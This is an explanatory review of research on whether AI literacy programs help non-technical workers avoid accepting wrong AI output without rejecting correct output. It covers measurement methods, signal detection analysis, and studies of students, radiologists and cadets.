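# Do AI Literacy Programs for Non-Technical Workers Reduce Overreliance?

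## What is overreliance, and how is it measured?

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting AI output that is wrong. A clerk who copies a false figure from a chatbot into a report is overrelying on AI, as is a nurse who follows a mistaken suggestion from diagnostic software. Professional skill does not always prevent it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases. A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had made them up.

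Employers and governments run AI literacy programs to teach people how AI systems work, how to use them and where they fail. One hope is that participants will stop accepting wrong output. But workers can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct output, so a study that counts only the wrong answers people accept will rate a course as successful even if it makes them suspicious of everything.

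### Who takes the programs, and what they learn

A non-technical worker is a person who uses AI at work without training in how to build such systems. The term describes their knowledge of AI, not their skill at their job, so it includes the lawyers with the invented citations. The U.S. Department of Labor published an AI literacy framework on 13 February 2026. Its premise, quoted in the law firm Fisher Phillips' guide *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers*, is that workers in every industry and occupation need a baseline of AI literacy.

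AI literacy means the knowledge and skills a person needs to use AI systems, judge their output and recognise their limits. *U.S. Department of Labor Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy* (Kelly, 2026) lists the five content areas in the department's framework: understanding AI principles, exploring uses, directing AI effectively, evaluating its outputs and using it responsibly. The principles include what the technology can and cannot do, according to HR Dive. Academic frameworks are similar. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests for teachers on a framework with four areas: knowing and understanding, using and applying, evaluating and creating, and ethics. In both frameworks, only one area deals directly with judging output, though lessons on AI's limitations are also relevant.

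Most studies of reliance have not looked at employees doing their own jobs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance by what people did. Twenty of them used lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and almost half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Someone sorting hotel reviews for a few dollars has less to lose from a mistake than an accountant signing a tax return, and less knowledge to help catch it.

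### The four outcomes

An AI output is right or wrong, and a person accepts or rejects it. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance is accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right outputs that they reject. The two rates have different denominators, so a course can lower one while raising the other.

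Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour, and they separate it from trust, which is an attitude. Their definition also covers handing an AI system a whole task that a person should keep, which is harder to test. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even against contrary evidence, is one of several causes of overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues also point to shortage of time, fluent and confident prose, and organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative. A worker with four minutes per case may accept a wrong answer without any bias towards machines, so a lesson about automation bias would presumably help them little.

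Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's actual reliability, either overall or case by case. Trust can be well calibrated overall but not case by case. For example, a manager may correctly believe that a tool is right nine times in ten, but that belief applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help the manager identify the wrong ones.

### The seeded-error test

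The most direct way to measure both error rates is to give people a mixture of correct and incorrect AI outputs and count which ones they accept and reject. Experimenters choose tasks whose right answers they know and prepare an AI output for each, deliberately including some that are wrong. They write these seeded errors themselves, instruct a model to defend a wrong answer, or use real mistakes that a system has made. Participants do not know which outputs are wrong. To judge a course, researchers compare people who took it with similar people who did not, ideally after assigning them at random.

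A test of overreliance has to include correct AI outputs as well as incorrect ones, because a person who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of errors.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied reliance on AI in conversations rather than on bare recommendations. In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates at an American university answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a language model, GPT-4.5, and answered them again. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. For one group it defended the right answer in all of the first four conversations, for another in half of them, and for a third in none.

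Such control makes experiments less like ordinary use. Jones and colleagues point out that an AI system might be more persuasive when its errors are inadvertent than when it argues for an assigned falsehood, in which case the test would understate the problem. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI system rather than a working one. The error rate also matters, because a participant who sees a wrong answer on every second item has much more reason to become wary than a worker whose tool is wrong once in fifty answers.

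Overreliance is harder to measure when the AI produces text. Most seeded-error tests ask for a choice between fixed options, but a chatbot's answer may be right in its first paragraph and wrong in its third, and a user may keep one and delete the other. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that accept-or-reject measures don't work for such answers, and they propose additions such as tracking how often users verify claims and how much of the AI text remains in the final version. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) took the second approach, measuring how closely the writing of 47 online participants resembled an AI suggestion. The suggestions contained no deliberate errors, so the study measured the AI's influence but not whether participants would have caught a mistake. Counting how many seeded false statements users leave in a longer document would be closer to testing how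 people use chatbots in an office.

### Which wrong answers count

Experiments calculate the "overreliance rate" in different ways. The simplest measure is the share of all wrong AI outputs that people accept. Ten of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used roughly this measure.

Another ten used a stricter approach. Participants first answer alone, then see the AI advice, then answer again, so that the researchers can see whether the advice changed anything. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out why this matters: when a person and an AI system agree from the start, nobody can infer from the final answer that the person relied on the system. The stricter approach therefore drops those cases and uses two ratios, for which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formal definitions:

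- **Relative AI reliance** takes the cases with a wrong first answer and right advice, and gives the share in which the person moved to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** takes the cases with a right first answer and wrong advice, and gives the share in which the person held on to the right answer.

The choice of count can greatly change the result. Suppose an AI system gives 20 wrong answers. The worker had already made the same mistake on 8 of them and keeps those answers. The worker was right at first on the other 12, but switches to the AI's wrong answer on 3. The simple count gives a rate of 55%, because the worker accepts 11 of the 20 wrong answers. The strict count gives 25%, because it includes only the 12 cases where the worker was right at first, and the AI misled them in 3 of those.

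The strict count isolates the AI's influence, which makes it useful to psychologists. The simple count is usually more relevant to whether training protects a workplace, because all 11 errors affect the employer, and a worker who asks a chatbot for a draft has often formed no first answer. Figures from the two kinds of experiment are not directly comparable.

### Why trust surveys, self-ratings and certificates fall short

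Seeded-error tests take effort to run, and most organisations have more readily available figures. The most common comes from a survey question about how much staff trust the AI system.

Surveys of trust give some information about reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust in an AI system and more willingness to rely on it were also more likely to follow its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the advice. But following advice is overreliance only when the advice is wrong, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between right and wrong advice.

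People can rate an AI assistant as unreliable and still follow its advice. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students whose assistant had been wrong four times in a row, and who had seen the correct answer after each conversation, rated its reliability at 2.5 on a 7-point scale but still followed it on 61% of final trials. The final question was the one each student had felt least sure of, and the assistant always argued against the student's own answer. Because the assistant was sometimes right on that question, the 61% is a rate of reliance, not overreliance. Across the four experiments, ratings and behaviour mostly moved together, but when they differed, the ratings were usually more sensitive to the assistant's quality. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in interviews with students, who cited invented facts and weak mathematics as reasons to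 distrust AI but still relied on it heavily. A course could therefore teach workers to voice more scepticism without changing their decisions.

Self-rated AI literacy is an even weaker substitute because it barely tracks tested knowledge. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled three studies of German-speaking adults that had collected both self-ratings and test scores, and found a correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three came from one research programme, and the largest has an unresolved inconsistency in its reported statistics, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Zhang and colleagues also found weak correlations, from 0.07 to 0.24, between self-rated and tested parts of AI literacy among 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan. A good test would measure knowledge more accurately, but Verí treats reliance as a separate thing to measure,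 since a person may know a great deal about AI and still rely on it poorly.

A certificate of completion shows only that someone took a course. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of teachers in Taiwan, 75 of the 186 with earlier AI literacy learning fell into a group that rated itself slightly above average but scored near or below average on the test. No such overconfident group emerged among the 102 teachers without that learning. But a group of 30 with low self-ratings and low scores appeared only among teachers without earlier learning, and Zhang and colleagues interpret the comparison as favourable to teaching. The survey took place only once, so it cannot establish whether courses made anyone overconfident.

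### Telling right from wrong, and readiness to accept

Overreliance can fall because workers get better at telling wrong output from right, or because they accept less output overall, whether right or wrong. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with picking out signals from noise, separates these two causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to human oversight in general, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to how people take advice.

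Imagine that each AI output leaves the worker with some impression of soundness. Right outputs leave a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap. The worker accepts any output whose impression passes a certain threshold. Discrimination is the ability to tell right output from wrong, and in this picture it is the distance between the averages of the two sets. Its usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"):

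d′ = z(acceptance rate for right output) − z(acceptance rate for wrong output)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(95%) is about 1.64. A person who accepts right and wrong output equally often has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate of acceptance is.

The height of the threshold, which reflects a person's general readiness to accept output, is measured by c, minus half the sum of the same two z values. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting, and a positive c towards rejecting. The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong output are equally spread out. They also need a fair number of seeded errors per person, since an acceptance rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z value.

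Berger and colleagues applied this method to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, from dermatologists and colonoscopy specialists to online participants judging reviews and news headlines. They used the strict count described above, which includes only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, meaning that people were weak at telling right AI answers from wrong ones and markedly reluctant to change their minds.

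More caution would not have helped most of these people. In one of the datasets, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time, while online participants working without it were right 51% of the time. Berger and colleagues conclude that those participants would have done better by accepting more advice, even if they had become no better at telling good advice from bad.

### A worked example

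An invented case shows how a course can reduce overreliance and still do harm. A worker receives 100 AI answers, of which 90 are right. Before training the worker accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. After training the figures are 80% and 45%. (The fractions in the table are averages over many such batches.)

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 90 | 85.5 | 72 |
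| Right answers rejected, of 90 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 10 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 10 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Correct accept-or-reject decisions | 89.5 | 77.5 |
| d′ | about 1.39 | about 0.97 |
| c | about −0.95 | about −0.36 |

The overreliance rate has dropped by 15 percentage points, but correct decisions have also fallen, from 89.5 to 77.5. Reporting only the overreliance rate would make the course look like a success. The worker is less inclined to accept the AI's advice, as c shows, but has also become worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

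Training has prevented 1.5 acceptances of wrong answers and caused 13.5 extra rejections of right ones, or nine times as many. The change is therefore worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is easy to believe for a drug dose, where a needless rejection takes a few minutes with a reference book, but hard to believe for the wording of a routine email.

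Even a worker who became more cautious, with no change in the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, would lose some correct decisions here. If d′ had stayed at 1.39 while acceptance of wrong answers fell to 45%, the worker would have accepted about 90% of right answers and made about 86 correct decisions. Because the AI is right 90 times in 100, a person who accepts everything without reading it makes 90 correct decisions, slightly more than this worker made before training. The number of correct decisions can therefore also mislead on its own. If only half of the AI answers had been right, the same before-and-after acceptance rates would have produced 67.5 correct decisions both times. A trial of a literacy program needs to report acceptance of right and wrong output separately, along with how often the AI was right, so that readers can weigh the gains and losses for their own workplace.

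### Rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one

When a task has only two possible answers, such as judging whether a review is genuine or fake, rejecting the wrong answer means choosing the right one. Many of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis collected had this form. With several options or free text, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and give a different wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis's table of outcomes records only whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right. It would therefore class someone who starts out wrong, rejects wrong advice and ends up with a different wrong answer as overreliant, even though that person did not take the advice.

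Some experiments give participants credit only when they replace the AI's wrong advice with a correct answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that this "corrective overriding" occurred on about 38 to 40% of trials with wrong advice. A low rate may mean that people believed the AI, or that they doubted it but had no better answer.

Doubting a chatbot's answer and correcting it require different knowledge. A payroll clerk may doubt a tax threshold that a chatbot gave because a course taught them that chatbots invent figures. To correct it, they need the current tax table or a colleague who knows it, and time to check.

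## Do people who know more about AI rely on it more wisely?

Studies so far do not show that people who know more about AI are better at rejecting its mistakes while still accepting its correct answers. In some experiments, people who know more follow AI advice less often, including good advice. In others, they are more confident but no more accurate. Skill at the task itself is more clearly linked to catching AI errors. Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, because researchers measured what people already knew, or thought they knew, and compared it with how they behaved.

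### Four steps to a caught error

If the chatbot gives the payroll clerk last year's tax threshold, the clerk must complete four steps to catch the error and can fail at any of them.

The clerk has to expect errors, which means knowing that a chatbot can produce a precise figure that is wrong. General lessons about AI teach this most directly. A clerk who has never heard of the problem won't expect errors, and a clerk who has learned a little about AI may not either, if what they learned impressed them and raised their expectations of it.

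Then the clerk has to notice that this answer looks suspicious. General knowledge of AI is less useful here, because chatbots tend to word wrong figures as confidently as right ones. The clerk is more likely to catch the error by knowing something about payroll, such as that the threshold went up in the spring.

After noticing a possible error, the clerk must still choose to check it. People let doubts go when forty payslips are due by noon, or when the tool has been right all week. Some employers require staff to check every figure, so that checking doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem and deciding to act, but staff then spend time checking all the answers that were right.

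Finally, the clerk has to be able to check, which takes payroll knowledge as well as the current tax table.

In an invented example, the clerk receives 100 wrong answers, is alert to possible errors for 90, notices something odd in half of those (45), checks 80% of the ones noticed (36), and finds the mistake in 70% of the checks (about 25). A lesson that kept the clerk alert for all 100 would raise the total to 28. A lesson that instead raised the noticing rate from 50% to 80% would raise it to about 40. The first lesson might do somewhat better than this, because an alert clerk probably also looks harder. But if most workers already know that chatbots make mistakes, telling them again can't achieve much.

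### Does knowledge of AI change how people take its advice?

The largest study of this question, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then usually received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

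Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to overrate it, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about the right amount. The results roughly fit this pattern. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, rose to 25% in the middle of the scale, and fell to 16% at the top.

One fifth of the scale measured knowledge of AI, using a two-question quiz. The rest measured familiarity (such as having read about AI in the news) and experience (such as programming or using AI applications). The quiz was very hard, and only 25 people got both questions right.

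More importantly, the 16% measures switching in general rather than overreliance. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, and their main measure counts every switch, whether it corrected a mistake or created one. A fall in switching could therefore mean less overreliance, more underreliance, or both. An additional analysis is more encouraging. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, the accuracy of switching rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This would mean that those with more AI background were better at telling right advice from wrong, though the result covers only part of the sample.

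An earlier experiment with clinicians shows why the distinction matters. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021). Twelve of the 17 cases came with a recommendation, supposedly from a machine-learning model (a type of AI that learns patterns from data). Eight recommendations were right and four were wrong, according to five specialists' ratings.

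Clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were "extremely familiar." But two thirds of the advice was good, and clinicians who claimed more familiarity made slightly less accurate choices overall (a correlation of −0.188). They were also slightly more confident in their choices and rated the recommendations as more useful, even though they followed them less.

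This looks like underreliance, but Jacobs and colleagues do not report the correlation separately for cases with and without advice, so the clinicians who claimed more familiarity may simply have been worse at choosing antidepressants. The clinicians also rated their familiarity with a single answer on a five-point scale in August 2019, when few of them had used anything like today's chatbots.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets scored about twice as high on the AI quiz, and were much less likely to accept wrong advice. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets switched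 to a wrong AI answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the comparison group. (The paper also gives figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of all the trials with AI advice, right or wrong.)

The analysis by Kahn and colleagues does not support attributing the cadets' results to their knowledge of AI. In a statistical model that included group membership, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores, only being a West Point cadet predicted who followed wrong advice. AI background had no significant effect. Cadets also differ from other young people in their military training and their motivation to identify aircraft correctly, and they took the test three years later. They also scored higher in practice (77% correct against 52%), but practice scores did not predict overreliance in the model.

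The two groups appear to have rejected right advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials, which would mean that the cadets avoided overreliance without becoming more suspicious of good advice. But this comparison is hard to interpret because the trial totals are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

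*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) used a questionnaire to sort 382 students at an American university by how they used chatbots for academic writing. Students' AI literacy scores were related to the type of reliance they described, such as strategic or dependent use, while their beliefs about the value of AI were related to how heavily they relied on it. This fits the idea that knowledge changes how people use AI more than how much they use it, but the survey did not test whether students could catch a wrong answer.

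### Does knowledge make people overconfident?

A worker who feels sure the work is correct has little reason to check it. Confidence therefore matters mainly at the third step, where AI literacy may be unhelpful.

The best-known evidence comes from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 246 American online participants 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to ask ChatGPT at least one question about each problem before answering. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. People who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5.

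Afterwards, participants filled in a 31-item questionnaire about their own AI literacy. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlation was 0.21, so these ratings accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the questionnaire, critical appraisal and practical application, were not significantly related to overestimation. None of the three parts was related to how many problems people solved.

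The more AI-literate participants were also no better at knowing which of their answers were wrong. Participants rated their confidence after each problem. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person are compared at random, the person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Self-rated AI literacy made no detectable difference to that figure. It measures how well people judged their own final answers, but many of those answers came straight from ChatGPT. When asked how they had used it, 59% of participants described heavy reliance, such as pasting in the question and accepting the reply.

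The study appeared in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2025. Co-author Robin Welsch summed it up in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* by saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The data don't establish that AI literacy causes overconfidence. People who tend to overrate themselves will probably claim both a good understanding of AI and a high test score, so the two claims will correlate even if knowledge of AI has no effect on confidence.

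A comparison with people who took the test without AI could have helped to settle this. If those who claimed technical understanding overrated themselves there too, ChatGPT would explain little of their overconfidence. Fernandes and colleagues included such a group in a second experiment with 452 participants, but did not give that group the AI literacy questionnaire. Although the experiment promised a bonus for accurate self-assessment, participants still overestimated their scores by about four points, with or without ChatGPT.

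*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of how they used generative AI at work. Workers who had more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, while those who had more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more. The participants are much closer to ordinary staff than online volunteers solving logic problems are. But the survey relied on workers' own accounts of their thinking and did not check whether the output was right. Some of the people who thought less about a task may have been correct that it needed little thought.

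Self-confidence is useful only when it is accurate. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested this by asking 732 American online participants to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. About two thirds of the participants saw an AI prediction alongside half of the photographs. The researchers used the other photographs to measure how good each participant was without help and how good they believed they were.

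The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Seeing its predictions raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%, but 68% of those who had its help would have done better by copying it every time. Most participants overrated themselves, by 10.6 points on average. Among people of equal skill, those whose self-judgment was one standard deviation more accurate gained about 1.4 points more from the AI. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

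Less confident people did relatively worse on photographs where the AI was wrong, while more confident people did relatively worse where it was right. So a course that simply tells staff to trust their own judgment could reduce overreliance among the underconfident but increase underreliance among everyone else. Caplin and colleagues did not train anyone. They cite earlier research in which training improved how well people judge their own accuracy, but leave open whether this would help people who work with AI. Guessing ages is also an unusually simple task, and participants had no time to look anything up and got no feedback on their mistakes.

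### Does it matter more to know the job?

A study of radiologists suggests how much skill at the task itself can matter. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast-imaging findings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

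| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience hardly mattered when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. A test with only correct suggestions would have shown almost none of this difference. This fits the four steps, because it takes skill in reading mammograms to recognise that a category doesn't match the image and to work out which one does.

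Even so, the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Its members averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. But there were only five of them, so the group's 45.5% accuracy is a rough figure. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, also notes that the radiologists did not read the images without AI for comparison. They would probably have made some of the same errors anyway, especially if the images were difficult.

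In another mammography experiment, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that readers also spent less time looking at those cases. This suggests that expert readers fail at the second step, because radiologists can't apply their years of training to a part of the image that they barely look at.

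*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, October 2026) later reviewed research on doctors' use of AI for diagnosis, including mammography experiments of this kind. It concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance still comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

The radiology results suggest that an experienced payroll manager with no AI training might catch more of a chatbot's errors about tax thresholds than a new recruit who has studied how chatbots work. No study described here tested this directly. If it is true, AI literacy courses will help least with new staff who use AI for work they have not yet learned to do themselves, and these may be the people employers most want to train.

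### Why this doesn't show what teaching would do

For several reasons, these results can't support predictions about the effects of training, for instance that a little will make staff overconfident or that a lot will make them careful.

In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with more AI background also trusted AI more. Learning about AI may build trust, or people who already like AI may be more likely to read about it. If enthusiasts both know more about AI and accept its answers more readily, knowledge will appear to cause overreliance even if it has no effect. An employer who sends a whole department on a course will also be teaching people who aren't enthusiastic about AI, so the survey pattern may not predict the course's effect.

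Relying on AI may also cause people to know more about it. Someone who relies on chatbots all day becomes familiar with them, and familiarity and experience made up four fifths of Horowitz and Kahn's scale. Overreliance may also prompt people to learn, as when a lawyer embarrassed by an invented citation reads about how language models work.

Self-ratings are another problem because, as Verí's analysis found, they barely track tested knowledge. The results from the Aalto study and from Jacobs and colleagues may therefore apply to people who think they understand AI, not necessarily to those who do. Poor measurement can hide a real benefit as easily as it can create the false appearance of harm. If actual knowledge did help people catch errors, a questionnaire that barely measures that knowledge would probably not detect the benefit.

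Even a sound estimate of how existing knowledge affects reliance on AI would not apply directly to a course. People learn about AI over years of reading, use and mistakes, while a workplace lesson may last an hour and cover only a few kinds of error. Measuring the effect of teaching requires randomised trials, which researchers have run on both short lessons and longer courses.

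## Do short lessons reduce acceptance of wrong answers?

A lesson of a few minutes can change how people think about AI, but there is little good evidence that it helps them accept fewer wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones. In the trial that measured both errors most directly, students rejected more right answers after reading a short text, and the trial was too small to show whether they accepted fewer wrong ones. Two earlier trials had better results. Larger trials since then found that brief lessons affect which questions people intend to ask a chatbot and how easily it persuades them, but neither result shows whether people catch wrong answers.

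### A four-minute text about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their final year of school to read one of two texts. The 17 students in the control group read a short introduction to what ChatGPT is and what it does well. The other 19 read the same introduction and then a lesson on how ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, how to write prompts, and where it goes wrong, with screenshots of real mistakes. They read that ChatGPT invents facts, repeats social biases, can fail at simple mathematics and logic, and sounds confident when it is wrong, and that its mistakes are hard to predict. On average, the lesson group read for 4.3 minutes and the control group for 0.9 minutes.

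Each student then worked on eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for grades 7 and 8. One puzzle asked how many ways there are to choose two training days a week that aren't next to each other. Each puzzle had a screenshot of a real ChatGPT answer below it. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Students first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they declined, they chose from four other answers.

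| | With the lesson (19 students) | Without the lesson (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 48.7% (37 of 76) | 55.9% (38 of 68) |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 36.8% (28 of 76) | 19.1% (13 of 68) |

The difference in underreliance was statistically significant (p = .025), but the difference in overreliance was not. Puppart and Aru conclude that the lesson failed to reduce overreliance and instead led students to ignore more correct answers. Their data reasonably support the claim about correct answers, but the claim about overreliance is weaker because a trial this small could easily miss a real benefit.

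### How much can 36 students show?

Students who read the lesson accepted wrong answers 7.2 percentage points less often than the control group. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The lesson might therefore have halved overreliance or made it noticeably worse.

The reported p-value for the difference in overreliance, .236, makes the result look slightly stronger than it is. It matches the study's t statistic (−0.73, with 28.78 degrees of freedom) only in a one-sided test, which can't detect whether the lesson increased overreliance. The usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about .47. The reported p-value for underreliance is already two-sided, so the two values are not comparable. The difference in overreliance is not significant in either test.

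How large would a trial have to be to settle the question? The effect size, d, is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, and here it was 0.25. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 250

With 19 and 17 students, the chance was only about one in nine. Puppart and Aru call for larger studies. They also suggest that the effect would probably not be large, but their confidence interval doesn't justify that.

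More puzzles would also have helped. Each student saw only four wrong answers, so luck on a single puzzle could move a student's overreliance rate by 25 percentage points. If each student had seen 20 similar wrong answers, about 130 students per group would probably have been enough. An employer testing its own course on a small workforce can therefore partly compensate with a longer test.

The rise in underreliance is better supported, but its size is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 33 points. The researchers set out mainly to measure overreliance. Two of the four puzzles also accounted for 31 of the 41 rejections of right answers, so a different set might have given a much smaller difference.

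The researchers also excluded five students, about a fifth of those assigned to the lesson, because they had spent less than 30 seconds on it. That makes sense for studying how the text affects people who read it, but an employer can't leave out staff who click straight through a training page. Dropping people from only one group can also make the two groups less alike.

### Better judgment or more suspicion?

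The students who read the lesson accepted 56% of ChatGPT's answers, right and wrong together, compared with 68% in the control group. They were correct to accept or reject an answer about 57% of the time, compared with about 62% in the control group.

Half of ChatGPT's answers in the test were wrong, which favoured suspicious students. If only 10% had been wrong and the students had behaved the same way, the lesson group would have decided correctly about 62% of the time and the control group about 77%. Students would probably behave differently with a more reliable tool, so these figures are not a forecast.

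A signal detection analysis gives a similar result. When the decisions in each group are pooled, d′ (the ability to tell right answers from wrong) was about 0.73 without the lesson and 0.37 with it. The measure of readiness to accept answers, c, was about −0.51 without the lesson and −0.15 with it, a shift towards rejecting. The fall in d′ could easily be due to chance in a trial of this size, but the shift towards rejecting is harder to explain that way.

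The content of the lesson may explain this. Students read that ChatGPT makes mistakes in mathematics and logic, then faced eight puzzles in those subjects. The warning applied equally to the right and wrong answers, so it gave students a reason to doubt all eight but didn't help them choose which to reject.

Puppart and Aru are unconvinced that seeing ChatGPT's flaws put students off its answers in general, because general aversion should have lowered overreliance too. But overreliance did fall in their sample, though not significantly, and the confidence interval includes a much larger fall, so general aversion fits the results fairly well.

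Spending longer on a decision did not clearly help either. Students who took longer over wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), which Puppart and Aru interpret as a sign that fast thinking causes overreliance. But students who took longer over right answers also rejected more of them (a correlation of 0.35), so taking longer was associated with rejecting answers whether they were right or wrong. The lesson didn't change how long students took.

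When students rejected a wrong answer, they usually failed to find the right one. Only 22 of 69 such rejections (32%) led to a correct solution, while choosing at random among the four remaining options would have produced 25%. So a lesson that made students reject every wrong answer would still have left most of them with a different wrong answer, unless it also made them better at the puzzles.

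The students may also have known the main message already. Those who read the lesson felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students were already well aware of those limitations.

Office staff differ from these students in ways that could make a lesson more or less effective. They work on familiar tasks, can look things up, and may face consequences for mistakes, whereas the students had only a chance of winning a €20 bookstore voucher. Staff can also follow the lesson's advice to ask ChatGPT the same question several times in different words, which the students couldn't do because they saw only a fixed screenshot.

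### Two earlier trials with better results

Puppart and Aru contrast their findings with two earlier experiments in which a short text reduced overreliance. One was *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021), which studied how people rely on a machine-learning model when cases differ from the data it learned from. For example, a model that learned to estimate house prices in cities may do badly on farmhouses. According to Puppart and Aru, a short text warning people that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced overreliance.

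That text had an advantage over the Estonian lesson because it described when errors are likely. A reader who can recognise an unusual case can doubt the model there and trust it elsewhere. The same advice is harder to apply to a chatbot, because people can often tell a farmhouse from a city flat but rarely know which subjects had too little coverage in a language model's training data.

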